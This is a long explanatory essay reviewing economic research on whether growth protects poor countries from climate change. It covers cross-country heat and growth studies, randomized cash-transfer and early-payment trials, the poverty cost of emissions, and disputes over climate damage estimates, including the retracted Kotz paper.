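Schelling expected people in poor countries to escape much of the danger from climate change by moving from farms to factories and offices. *Climate Change, the Food Problem, and the Challenge of Adaptation through Sectoral Reallocation* (Nath, 2025) explains why warming might keep them on farms.

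Heat reduces output in factories and services too, but less than in farming. A hot country would therefore gain by manufacturing more and importing more of its food from cooler places. But poor families spend much of their income on food and cannot cut back far, and high trade costs make imported food expensive. If harvests fall, the country may need more farmers to grow the same amount of food.

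Suppose a country grows all its own food and 60% of its workers farm. If warming cuts output per farmer by 10%, the country needs 60/0.9, or about 67%, of its workers in farming to produce as much food as before. Warming has then pushed workers into the industry it damages most. A country that could import the missing food cheaply would not need the extra farmers.

Nath combined estimates of this kind with a model of world trade. In his simulations, warming shifts little farming away from the places it damages most, and lower trade costs would considerably reduce the harm to the poorest countries. Growth can still move people out of farming, as it did in Schelling's examples, because richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food. But a slow-growing country may also need cheaper imports, and it cannot count on warming to speed up that move.

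### Are rich economies protected?

Economists disagree more about whether wealth protects a country's total output from heat. Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, compared hotter and cooler years in the same countries over about half a century. In poor countries, a year that was 1°C hotter than usual lowered economic growth by about 1.3 percentage points and hurt both farming and industry. They found no clear effect in rich countries.

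Most poor countries are hot and most rich ones are cool, so this difference may come from heat rather than poverty, which would weaken the support for the vulnerability claim. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, argued that heat explains it. In their data from 166 countries, growth is highest at an average temperature of about 13°C. Warming helps countries colder than that and harms hotter ones, whether rich or poor.

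On the 2015 curve, a country with an average temperature of 25°C loses about 1.2 percentage points of growth in a year that is 1°C hotter, which is close to Dell and colleagues' estimate for poor countries. A country at 13°C loses almost nothing. The two studies therefore give similar estimates for a country like Ghana today, but different ones for a Ghana as rich as France. If Dell and colleagues are right, a richer Ghana would be largely safe, whereas on the 2015 curve it would still lose about as much growth in a hot year as it does now.

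This is hard to settle with data because few countries are both hot and rich. The obvious examples, Singapore and the Gulf states, have unusual economies. Singapore has hardly any farming, and oil prices affect the Gulf states far more than a hot summer does.

Burke and colleagues used updated data to test whether the curve has flattened as the world has grown richer, and found that it had not. They also found that the damage tropical cyclones do to later economic growth had not declined between 1965 and 2019 and, if anything, had increased. Within the United States, however, the effect of temperature on incomes was 20% to 30% smaller in the most recent period than in earlier ones. This suggests that at least one rich economy has become better protected, though much of the country has a mild climate.

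National averages also hide poor people in rich countries. *Climate shocks and the distribution of income and wealth* (2026), a technical note from the World Inequality Lab, cites an earlier American study which estimated that unchecked warming would cost the poorest counties between 2% and 20% of their income. It also cites Dang and colleagues (2026), who used data from regions within countries and found that 1°C of warming raises the poverty rate by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and that country-level data understate the effect.

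Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue that the historical record cannot show how climate affects the economy. Pielke (2026), in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, agrees and thinks the question was never really answerable. If they are right, statistical studies of output can support neither the large projected losses nor the finding that rich economies are safe.

Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, reviews studies of output, health, conflict, food, disasters and migration. He argues that their findings are increasingly consistent with one another, and that unmitigated warming will probably do substantial and unequal harm. The evidence on deaths and harvests does not depend on the dispute over GDP, and it seems a more reliable guide to who is vulnerable than the GDP evidence.

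### Sensitivity over the past half-century

If growth steadily protects people, the effect of the same weather should shrink as incomes rise. Burke and colleagues tested this for 21 outcomes, each with at least 20 years of data. They estimated how much 1°C of warming, or a fixed change in rain or wind, affected each outcome in successive periods.

| Change in sensitivity | Number of outcomes | Examples |
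|---|---|---|
| Clearly fell | 6 | US maize, EU wheat, US violent crime |
| Clearly rose | 5 | Brazilian maize and soy, African civil conflict, US suicides |
| No clear change | 10 | Most other crops, US flood damage |

The test includes protection from any source, so it does not isolate the effect of income. Better forecasts could reduce harm, and a worsening harmful influence could hide the benefit of economic growth. "No clear change" can also mean that the data were too noisy to detect a real improvement.

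Even some of the six successes are doubtful. The sensitivity of US maize fell early but has changed little since, and progress on American injury deaths has partly reversed. The European result for deaths shows how the measure can mislead. Suppose 1°C of warming causes 3 heat deaths and prevents 5 cold deaths, saving a net 2 lives. If people then become more vulnerable to cold, the same warming might prevent 7 cold deaths and save a net 4 lives. This counts as adaptation to climate change under the measure, although more people die in winter. Part of the improvement in weekly European data came from this kind of change.

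A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog therefore recommends examining several temperatures separately, since people may be adapting to some and not to others. Burke and colleagues do this for deaths and find the rebound in American heat deaths described above.

The Breakthrough Institute's *No, Our Adaptation to Global Warming Is Not Largely Fictional* objects on different grounds, noting that crop yields have risen steadily while the climate has warmed. As with Burgess's example of Brazilian cereals, bigger harvests do not show that heat does less harm.

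Evidence from comparing places seems to conflict with evidence from following them over time. Hsiang co-wrote both the study in which income flattens the death curve and the one that finds little general progress. Burke and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of evidence are compatible if protection develops slowly. Differences between rich and poor places may reflect many decades of building, learning and institutional change, which a study of a few decades would mostly miss.

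That explanation is plausible, but it weakens Schelling's argument that development helps people sooner than emissions cuts do. If higher incomes take several decades to produce safer homes and cities, some of the climate protection from today's growth will also arrive late, though bed nets, warnings and air conditioners work faster.

About two-thirds of the 21 outcomes come from the United States or Europe, which were already rich when the data began. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a very poor country escapes poverty, where Carleton and colleagues' curve implies that each extra dollar protects most. Reliable death records from poor, hot countries would help answer that question more than another reanalysis of American data.

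The table includes both comparisons between richer and poorer places and changes over time. "No protection found" means that studies have not detected a weaker effect of weather where or when people were richer, which does not prove that money cannot help.

| Does income protect? | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | Deaths from heat | Hot days kill fewer people in richer places. Air conditioning greatly reduced US heat deaths, though they have recently rebounded. |
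| Partly | African crop yields | Adaptation and income growth cut the projected loss in 2098 from 16% to 11.6%, with no separate figure for income. |
| Partly | Violent crime | Heat raises crime less in wealthier neighbourhoods, and the US effect has fallen by about a third since the 1980s. |
| Disputed | National output | Hot years clearly hurt poor countries, but most of those are also hot. The worldwide curve has not flattened. |
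| No protection found | Crop yields in rich breadbaskets | Adaptation and income growth barely change the projected North American loss. |
| No protection found | Economic growth after cyclones | The worldwide effect has not declined since 1965. |
| No protection found | US flood damage | Heavy rain had a slightly larger proportional effect in 2008–2017 than in 1988–1997. |
| No protection found | US deaths in the 15 years after a cyclone | The effect has changed little since the 1950s. |

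## Experiments: does money itself protect poor households?

An experiment can separate the effect of income from the effect of the hospitals and public services that usually come with it. If a government chooses by lottery which poor villages receive money, any other differences between those villages and the rest are due to chance. When drought hits some areas harder than others, researchers can check whether it does less harm in the villages that received money.

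They estimate an equation of this kind for household consumption, in percentage terms:

change in consumption = a × money + b × drought + c × (money × drought)

Here a is what the money adds in an ordinary season, b is what a household that received no money loses to drought, and c is the part of that loss that the money prevents. The vulnerability claim depends on c, because a programme can have a large a and a c of zero. Its recipients are then better off in every season but lose the same share of their consumption to drought as households that received none.

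### A lottery in Nicaragua

Macours, Premand and Vakis (2022), in *Transfers, Diversification and Household Risk Strategies*, studied 4,021 poor households in northwest Nicaragua, most of which farmed without irrigation. After a severe drought in 2004, the government ran a one-year aid programme there. One lottery chose 56 communities for the programme and left another 50 as a control group. A second lottery divided the eligible households in the 56 communities among three packages:

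- a basic cash transfer, worth about 18% of a household's usual annual spending, on condition that children attended school and health services
- the same transfer plus a vocational course for one member of the family
- the same transfer plus a $200 grant and some advice for starting a small business outside farming.

The second and third packages cost about the same.

The researchers returned in 2008, about two years after the programme ended. Between 3% and 69% of households reported a drought that season, depending on the area. The table combines the researchers' estimates and sets the consumption of a control household in an average area at 100. In the "worse drought" column, another 15 in every 100 households in the area report a drought.

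| Package | Average area | Worse drought | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89 | 11% |
| Basic transfer | 102 | 91 | 11% |
| Transfer and training | 102 | 98 | 5% |
| Transfer and business grant | 108 | 107 | 1% |

The basic transfer raised consumption by nearly 30% while the government paid it, but two years later it gave no detectable protection. Training made no clear difference in an average area but cut the drought loss by more than half. The grant raised consumption and prevented nearly all of the loss. When Macours and colleagues measured drought by lost maize instead of households' reports, both training and the grant offset the whole loss.

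The two packages worked differently. Grant recipients were 13 percentage points more likely than control households to run a business outside farming, such as a bakery or a corner shop, so less of their income depended on rain. Trainees mostly carried on as before in normal conditions, but during drought they took more paid work outside farming, and more of them left home to find it. Protection was stronger among households that had relied on only one or two kinds of work before the programme, as one would expect if the protection came from a second source of income.

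Macours and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that the grant had its effect simply because those households had received more money. That would not explain the effect on trainees, because the programme paid their fees directly to the training providers.

The size of the protection is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers use households' own reports of drought, the grant prevents a loss of only about 2%, which could be due to chance. When they instead predict drought in each area from dry spells and temperature, the figure is 10%. They sensibly prefer the second method because a family that copes well may not report a drought at all. But the main result then depends on how well a few weather variables reflect what happened to the crops.

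### Regular cash in Niger

Cash transfers protected poor households from drought in Niger. *Cash transfers, climatic shocks and resilience in the Sahel* (Premand and Stoeffler, 2022) combined a randomized trial of a government programme with satellite rainfall records. According to a summary of the working paper *Do cash transfers foster resilience?*, the programme paid poor rural households about $20 a month for two years, with no conditions. Consumption rose by about 10% on average, with most of the increase among households hit by drought.

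For those households, the gain was larger than the transfer itself. Premand and Stoeffler attribute this to savings and to steadier income from farms and small businesses when the rains failed. A family with some cash does not have to eat the seed it saved for planting or sell off its market stall's stock.

This seems to conflict with the failure of the basic transfer in Nicaragua, but those payments lasted only one year and had stopped about two years before the researchers measured their effect. Most families had probably spent any savings from them by then.

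### Paying before or after the disaster

Most recent trials give money to every group and vary only when it arrives, so they can show how much earlier payment helps, but not how much cash helps compared with no cash.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) compared cash paid within days of a flood with the same amount paid months later, in Bangladesh and Nepal. The aim was to learn whether early payment makes people better off overall or only makes the benefit arrive sooner. *When Aid Arrives Matters*, a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago, where two of the researchers work, reports that fast payment improved outcomes. The UN World Food Programme's *Impact evaluation of Anticipatory Action in Nepal* (2025) reports that people paid early had better food security and psychological well-being than those who received the usual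 later aid, and that the benefits continued into the recovery.

A trial in northeast Nigeria, reported in the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes*, had similar results. Households that received cash before a flood prepared more, invested more in productive assets and resorted less to harmful ways of coping than households paid afterwards. Both groups ate much better than before the transfers, but this is weaker evidence because food supplies also change with the season and the trial had no comparison group without cash.

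Drought develops slowly enough for a government to act months ahead. Niger's scheme uses a satellite index of whether crops have had enough water, and pays out when the index falls 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season. Help can then arrive three to five months earlier than traditional aid, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. The first payments went to 15,400 households from March 2022.

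Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025), in *The Earlier the Better?*, used the scheme to compare large payments before the *lean season*, the hungry months before the next harvest, with the traditional payments during it and with smaller payments spread over the year. The large early payments improved consumption and well-being more than the traditional ones did before and during the lean season, but that advantage was gone by the end of it. The researchers also found no effect on how people earned their living, so the early money left families no better protected against the next bad year.

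An older trial in Niger was more disappointing. Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger* reports that starting payments two months earlier improved food security for a while. The researchers had hoped this would also reduce child malnutrition, but they found no evidence that it did.

### The 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The best-known study of cash before a flood has a comparison group that was not meant to receive any, but the group was not chosen at random. In July 2020, river forecasts showed that an extreme flood was about to move down the Jamuna. The World Food Programme sent 23,434 very poor households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. To save time, it used a single mobile money company, bKash, so households on the same aid lists without an active bKash account got nothing. About three months later, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The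 Importance of Being Early?*, surveyed 6,803 households that had been sent the money and 2,235 that had not.

| Outcome | No transfer | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Moved livestock to safety before the flood peak | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | about 11% |

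The last row comes from a smaller survey in December, in which people had to remember what had happened in July. Recipients also lost somewhat fewer animals, but Pople and colleagues found no clear improvement in adults' diets.

The comparison depends on the assumption that having an active bKash account was a matter of luck. Accounts lapse after six months without use, so people without an active one might have been poorer or less organised. But the two groups were about equally likely to have used some digital wallet recently, and recipients had only slightly more schooling. The effects on children's meals and life satisfaction were also similar among people with no schooling. Still, the researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood.

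The payment may also have worked partly as a warning. Only 60% of the comparison group said they had received a warning, and households that suddenly got money from an aid agency could have taken it as a sign that a flood was coming. Pople and colleagues could not separate this effect from the effect of the money itself. The distinction matters because warnings are cheap, and Bangladesh's cyclone programme had already shown that they can save many lives when people have a shelter to go to. According to Rest of World, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, planned for 2026 a randomized trial of early flood payments in the same part of Bangladesh, covering more than 100,000 families.

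### Rural banks, guaranteed work and Mexican transfers

Researchers have also used changes in government policy as *natural experiments*, in which a rule rather than a lottery decides who gets help. Their findings are less certain than those from trials, but they cover whole regions and include outcomes such as deaths and violence, which are too rare for most trials to measure.

*Weather, Climate Change and Death in India* (2017), by Robin Burgess, Deschênes and colleagues, found that hot days raised death rates in the Indian countryside but had much less effect in cities. (A different Burgess co-wrote *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*.) Heat was dangerous in the growing season, when it also damages crops and farm wages, which suggests that many people died because they had become poorer and not from heatstroke alone. From 1977 to 1990, banks had to open four branches in places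 that had none for each branch they opened in a town that already had one. Heat killed fewer people where this rule had brought more rural branches.

Families with a bank nearby could save in good years and borrow in bad ones. But the new branches probably also made the countryside richer, so credit may not account for all of the protection the study found.

India's rural employment guarantee, which began in 2006, offers every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (Fetzer 2020) found that violence used to rise after a poor monsoon, but did so much less once the guarantee arrived. The programme works like insurance, because people take up more work when their crops fail. But the poorest districts received it first, so other changes there could explain some of the difference.

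Cash has not had the same effect on conflict everywhere. *Cash and Conflict*, by Premand and Rohner, used the random rollout of government transfers among nearly 4,000 villages in Niger over seven years. The transfers did not reduce conflict and may have increased it for a short time, largely because foreign rebel groups such as Boko Haram carried out more attacks. Premand and Rohner suggest that such groups have a reason to sabotage a government programme that works. The study covers conflict in general, not just conflict after bad weather, so it does not contradict Fetzer's result, but it is a reason for caution in applying that result elsewhere.

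The natural experiment that comes closest to testing income itself is from Mexico. *Can Social Protection Reduce Environmental Damages?* (Garg, McCord and Montfort, 2020) found that homicides increase on hot days, and that cash transfers to poor families removed between half and two-thirds of the increase. Lost harvests cannot explain the increase, because it appears on the same day as the heat. It is unclear why the money helps, but it may reduce stress at home or pay for a fan.

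### How the money protects

Of the possible explanations for lasting protection, higher spending in general has the least support. The basic Nicaraguan transfer raised spending a great deal but had no lasting effect that helped households in a later drought. The Mexican result may be an exception, but it concerns violence, not food or income.

The evidence that a second source of income protects households is better. Both Nicaraguan packages that provided one still protected households after the payments ended, and the households that had depended most on farming benefited most. In Niger, too, the money helped people keep earning.

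Credit and insurance also seem to work, if people can count on them. The Indian bank branches are one example, and a randomized trial in Bangladesh by Lane (2024) is another. Pople and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that guaranteed access to loans after a flood changes what families do before it. A farmer who knows a loan will be available can take more risk with a crop. Ordinary weather insurance has a worse record. Macours and colleagues describe the trial results as mixed, partly because few farmers sign up. The Indian employment guarantee avoids that problem because nobody has to buy a policy in advance.

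These findings fit Schelling's argument about leaving the land quite well, since a family that runs a village bakery depends a little less on farming. They give less support to the idea that any extra income protects poor households. If growth only raised earnings from rain-fed maize, families might remain about as vulnerable to drought as before.

### From a village to a country

None of these studies tests national growth. A $200 grant from outside the village differs from 3% annual growth, which also changes wages, prices, tax revenue and where people live. The grant also differs from the untargeted aid in Tol's simulations, because the Nicaraguan government chose poor recipients and told them what the money was for. The experiments are good evidence that well-designed transfers can reduce vulnerability, but only indirect evidence that growth does.

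Protection that works for one village may also fail when a disaster hits the whole region. In Nicaragua, the packages protected households better when neighbouring areas had escaped the worst of the drought. A baker needs customers who can still afford bread, and a trainee needs an employer who is hiring. Severe warming would damage many areas at once, so the packages would probably give households less protection than the table shows.

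Macours and colleagues say that they studied short-term shocks, not adaptation to long-term climate change. Savings, loans and emergency cash help a family survive a bad year until a better one comes. But if harvests fail more and more often, the savings run out and the family cannot repay the loan.

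## Accounting studies: the emissions growth adds and the growth warming removes

Decades of national growth have a large effect on the climate because factories, cars and air conditioners still run mostly on fossil fuels, whereas a cash grant to a Nicaraguan village has no measurable effect. Warming may also slow the growth that should protect people. Economists, many at the World Bank, have tried to measure the effect of growth on the climate and the effect of warming on growth.

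### What ending poverty adds to emissions

*The Climate Implications of Ending Global Poverty* (Wollburg, Hallegatte and Mahler, 2023) estimates how much more the world would emit if every poor country grew enough to end extreme poverty. A country meets that goal when no more than 3% of its people live on less than $2.15 a day.

Earlier researchers had calculated the emissions from raising only poor people's consumption to the poverty line. For example, Bruckner, Hubacek and Shan found in *Impacts of poverty alleviation on national and global carbon emissions* that this would add at most 1.6% to 2.1% to world carbon emissions. Wollburg and colleagues thought this approach too optimistic because poverty falls mainly through the growth of whole economies, which also raises consumption among better-off people in poor countries.

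The calculation starts with how much growth each country needs. GDP per head would have to rise by 183% in Ethiopia and by an average of 215% in sub-Saharan Africa. The calculation then uses past patterns to convert this growth into emissions. On average, 1% more GDP per head raises energy use by 1%, and 1% more energy use raises emissions by 0.7%. Energy efficiency also improves by about 1% a year whether or not a country grows.

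| Poverty line, per day | Extra emissions in 2050 (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | As a share of 2019 world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | 2.4 billion | 4.9% |
| $3.65 | 7.4 billion | 15.3% |
| $6.85 | 22.1 billion | 45.7% |
| $15 | 56.9 billion | 118% |

The extra emissions for the lowest poverty line build up slowly and total roughly 33 billion tonnes by 2050. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, they would warm the world by about 0.015°C. That is too little warming to be a reasonable objection to ending extreme poverty, and the version in *Nature* is aptly titled *Ending extreme poverty has a negligible impact on global greenhouse gas emissions*.

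But the calculation leaves out any growth after a country reaches the target, which India was on course to do in 2027. A family living on $2.15 a day has little protection against hazards of any kind. Schelling's example of a safe country was Singapore, and for Ethiopia to resemble it, incomes there would have to rise far beyond even the $15 line. If growth on that scale happened everywhere and followed past patterns of energy use, world emissions would more than double.

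The past may be a poor guide to how much growth will add to emissions, since solar power is now cheap. Wollburg and colleagues estimate that if every country matched the best historical performance on inequality, energy efficiency and clean energy, ending extreme poverty would add 90% less to emissions than it otherwise would.

### Emissions-adjusted poverty

To compare the poverty that growth ends with the poverty its emissions cause, Hallegatte, Mahler and Decerf (2026), in *The Poverty Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, introduced a measure called *emissions-adjusted poverty*:

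emissions-adjusted poverty = share of people in extreme poverty + γ × emissions per person

The first term covers poverty in the country now. The second covers the poverty that the country's emissions this year will cause worldwide by 2100. The total reaches zero only when a country has no extreme poverty and no net emissions.

The parameter γ is the number of *person-years* of extreme poverty that each unit of emissions adds, with one person-year being one person in poverty for one year. To estimate it, Hallegatte and colleagues calculate how much each country warms when emissions rise, how much that warming lowers incomes, and how many people fall below the poverty line each year as a result. They find that a kiloton (1,000 tonnes) of carbon dioxide adds about two person-years.

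The social cost of carbon usually gives a dollar lost by a rich person the same weight as a dollar lost by a poor one. Hallegatte and colleagues instead count only whether people are above or below the poverty line, which they consider easier to explain to the public than a formula that weights everyone's losses. Their count therefore leaves out losses that don't move anyone across the line, such as a farmer's income falling from $2 a day to $1, or from $20 to $10.

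The world's emissions in 2024 will add 141 million person-years of extreme poverty by 2100. The World Bank's guide to replicating the paper attributes 93 million of these to lower average incomes. The rest presumably arise because climate damage hits poorer households harder. At two person-years per kiloton, carbon dioxide accounts for only about 80 million of the 141 million, so methane and other gases probably contribute a lot. Methane does most of its warming within a few decades, while many people are still poor.

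Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The Poverty Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a university summary, reports that high- and upper-middle-income countries cause most of this future poverty but suffer little of it, while Sub-Saharan Africa suffers a disproportionate share.

With this estimate of γ, emitting the 33 billion tonnes needed to end extreme poverty would add about 66 million person-years of poverty. The same growth would lift just over 1 billion people out of poverty by 2050. If that number rose steadily from zero, the growth would prevent more than 13 billion person-years of poverty by then, about 200 times as many as the emissions would add.

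### Ethiopia and the United States

A rough calculation shows why growth looks good on this measure in poor countries and often bad in rich ones. Bruckner and colleagues put the average carbon footprint at 14.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the United States and less than 0.2 tonnes in Ethiopia. The calculation assumes that 30% of Ethiopians and 1% of Americans are extremely poor, and that 1% growth reduces the number of poor people by 1% and raises emissions by 0.7%.

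| Per million people | Ethiopia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| In extreme poverty now | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Future person-years of poverty from this year's emissions | 400 | 29,000 |
| Emissions-adjusted poverty | 30.04% | 3.9% |
| Fewer poor people each year after 1% growth | 3,000 | 100 |
| Future person-years of poverty added each year by that growth | 3 | 203 |

The benefit is about a thousand times the cost in Ethiopia, while in the United States the cost is about twice the benefit. Using detailed data, Hallegatte and colleagues likewise find that growth reduces poverty on balance in poor countries, even at historical carbon intensities, but that in many rich countries it adds to poverty unless it becomes cleaner.

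The result for poor countries is much more secure than the result for rich ones. The estimate of two person-years depends on forecasts of growth, climate damage and inequality for the rest of the century, all of which could be badly wrong. In the example, γ would have to be a thousand times higher to reverse the result for Ethiopia, but halving it would reverse the result for the United States. American growth would also do more good than harm if each 1% of growth raised emissions by less than about 0.34%. American emissions have fallen since 2005 while the economy has grown.

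The measure also understates the benefits of growth in rich countries because it counts the harm their emissions do abroad but not the good their growth does there. For example, when Americans earn more, they buy more Ethiopian coffee. In Tol and Dowlatabadi's malaria simulation, a 1% loss of income in rich countries reduced Africa's income by 2.9%. Even a small fraction of that effect could outweigh the 203 person-years.

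Counting person-years of poverty also allows a crude comparison of emissions cuts with cash aid. At $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide ($73 per tonne of carbon), cutting a kiloton of carbon dioxide costs $20,000 and prevents two person-years of extreme poverty, or $10,000 for each. Hallegatte and colleagues' data use a poverty line of $3 a day, so raising somebody with no income to that line costs at most $1,095 a year. Cash therefore prevents more poverty per dollar unless the emissions cut costs less than about $2.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide ($8 per tonne of carbon). This comparison leaves out deaths, lost species, harm to everybody above the poverty line and everything after 2100. It also addresses how to reduce poverty in general, rather than how to reduce climate harm.

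### A smaller economy or a slower one

Warming can lower output in two ways. A *level effect* makes the economy smaller by some percentage, after which it grows at its old rate. A *growth effect* lowers the growth rate, so the loss gets bigger every year the warming lasts.

A hypothetical country has an income of $1,000 per person, which would grow by 3% a year in a stable climate. Warming could either permanently lower its output by 1% or slow its growth to 2% a year.

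| Year | No warming | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,030 | $1,020 | $1,020 |
| 10 | $1,344 | $1,331 | $1,219 |
| 50 | $4,384 | $4,340 | $2,692 |

The two effects look the same after one year, but after fifty years the level effect has reduced the country's income by 1% and the growth effect has reduced it by 39%. The country reaches $4,384 about four months late with the level effect and about 25 years late with the growth effect. Schelling assumed a level effect when he estimated that Americans would reach their 2050 income in 2051.

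The lost income also leaves people less protected against climate damage. If damage as a share of income has Tol's income elasticity of −0.36, being 39% poorer raises that share by about 19%.

Economists test whether heat lowers only the level of output or also its growth rate by looking at what happens after a hot year. If heat affects only the level, growth should rebound when the weather returns to normal. If there is no rebound, the hot year has done lasting damage, and permanent warming will do more of it every year. With only fifty or sixty years of data, a slow recovery is hard to distinguish from no recovery. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review, describes one set of estimates in which the harm to output per head continues for at least seven years.

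In *Temperature impacts on economic growth warrant stringent mitigation policy*, Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz (2015) divided the world in the DICE model into a rich region and a poor one, and let warming reduce growth by the amounts that Dell, Jones and Olken had estimated. With no climate policy, annual growth in the poor region fell from 3.2% to 2.6%, which left people there about 40% poorer in 2100. The social cost of carbon rose to about $220 per tonne of carbon dioxide ($807 per tonne of carbon), and the best policy in the model kept warming below 2°C by eliminating emissions quickly.

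Moore and Diaz also found that much smaller emissions cuts were best if countries became less sensitive to warming as they developed. The growth effect therefore doesn't refute Schelling's argument, but it makes the outcome depend on whether a country develops before serious warming arrives. A country that grows early may escape most of the slowdown, while one that is still poor by then may remain poor.

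### How much output does warming destroy?

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated that 1°C of warming reduces world GDP by over 20% in the long run, one of the largest estimates so far. In an earlier version of the paper, they had estimated 12%. In their 2024 slides, they put the loss implied by earlier studies at 1% to 3% per degree.

The difference comes from the temperature measure Bilal and Känzig use. Most researchers compare each country's hot and cool years and remove whatever affected all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead study natural ups and downs in global temperature, which they find are much more closely related to extreme weather. A hotter than usual world also harms many countries at the same time, so they can't so easily help each other through trade.

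The estimate implies a social cost of carbon above $1,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide (Bilal and Känzig), or about $4,400 per tonne of carbon, more than ten times the average in Tol's database. At that value, even very expensive emissions cuts would be worth making, and Bilal and Känzig conclude that the United States would benefit from decarbonising even if other countries did not.

Even so, a 20% loss would not cancel out the development of the country in the example. After fifty years it would have about $3,500 per person instead of $4,384, which is still three and a half times what it started with. The danger is much greater for countries that hardly grow.

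The method also gives Bilal and Känzig only about sixty years of data to work with, because there is one world temperature per year. Some hot years may have coincided with economic trouble that had other causes. They test for this, but the short record limits what the tests can show. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research centre, praises the attempt to capture shocks that countries share, but points out that a single worldwide effect hides the differences between countries. Testing the vulnerability claim depends most on those differences.

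*Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) estimates that a hotter world lowers growth in nearly all economies, both advanced and emerging. A hot year in one country does less consistent harm, most of it in certain emerging economies. Wealth might therefore protect a country from its own hot years but not from global warming. In the same model, though, growth initially rises in every economy studied when world temperature becomes more volatile. This result is hard to explain, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other estimates.

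Other researchers find smaller losses. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021) tested 800 versions of the equation linking temperature to GDP and found that many predicted new data equally well, including some with no temperature effect. Estimates for 2100 ranged from an 84% loss to a 359% gain in versions with growth effects. Versions with level effects gave losses of around 1% to 3%, and the evidence from delayed effects favoured these versions. Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow (2024) argue that warming slows a country's growth for years but not permanently, because the spread of new technology between countries keeps their growth rates from diverging indefinitely. Their projected losses are three to five times those from a level effect, and a quarter to a half of those from a growth effect.

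That middle position seems the most plausible, because it fits both the slow recoveries in the data and the very fast growth of hot countries such as Singapore. Some critics, however, reject this kind of estimate altogether. Pielke's *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* describes how Curtin and Burgess re-examined three influential papers, including those by Bilal and Känzig and by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. They found that a few unusual observations unrelated to weather drove the results, and that the results changed with the choice of equation. Barker's *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* separately disputes the 23% loss by 2100 that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel projected.

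### A retraction and its consequences

*The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz (2024), projected that the world would lose 19% of its income by about 2050 whatever happened to emissions. *Nature* published the paper but retracted it in December 2025, so its numbers can't be treated as established.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* explains that part of the problem was an error critics found in Uzbekistan's data. The global results were surprisingly sensitive to this data. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic, Schötz, argued that regions within a country tend to do well or badly together, so the data contained less independent information than Kotz and colleagues had assumed and the true uncertainty was wider. Kotz and colleagues say their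 main conclusions survive in a revised analysis, which must go through peer review again.

The retraction also matters for the poverty estimates. Hallegatte and colleagues took their damage figures from a 2024 paper by Waidelich and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change*. The journal has issued a publisher's correction to that paper but has not retracted it. However, Bentze, Mahler and Wollburg (2025), in *The Present-Day Poverty Consequences of Climate Change*, describe the paper's approach as similar to that of Kotz and colleagues. The estimate of two person-years per kiloton may therefore share some of the retracted paper's weaknesses. A very large error in the damage estimates could leave the conclusion for Ethiopia unchanged, but not the one for the United States.

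Bentze and colleagues use the equation from the retracted paper, but apply it to national data instead of the faulty regional data. This avoids the original Uzbek error and the problem of neighbouring regions, but it doesn't show that the equation is right.

### Poverty in 2050

Bentze and colleagues estimate that 808 million people were in extreme poverty in 2024, living on less than $3 a day, and that without climate change 79 million of them would have been above that line. By their estimate, climate change had cut consumption by 6% for the poorest tenth of the world's people and by 0.5% for the richest tenth.

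| | People in extreme poverty because of climate change |
|---|---|
| Peak, around 2010 | 95 million |
| 2024 | 79 million |
| 2050, if emissions had stopped at once | about 60 million |
| 2050, low emissions | 98 million |
| 2050, high emissions | 141 million |

South Asia provides the best support for Schelling here. The number of people there whom climate change kept in extreme poverty fell from 39 million in 2014 to 16 million in 2024, even as the climate kept warming. In sub-Saharan Africa, where growth was weaker, the number reached 39 million and was still rising.

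But in this model growth does not reduce the percentage of income a country loses to warming, because the equation lets sensitivity vary with a country's climate but not its wealth. South Asians became safer only in that more of them could lose 5% of their income and stay above $3 a day. With a poverty line of $8.30 a day, climate change keeps 330 million people poor in 2050 under low emissions and 498 million under high emissions.

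In 2050, about 43 million more people would be below the $3 poverty line with high emissions than with low emissions. Some 600 million would be extremely poor that year even without climate change, so growth can do far more than emissions cuts to reduce poverty over this period. As with the hunger simulations, stopping in 2050 favours that conclusion.

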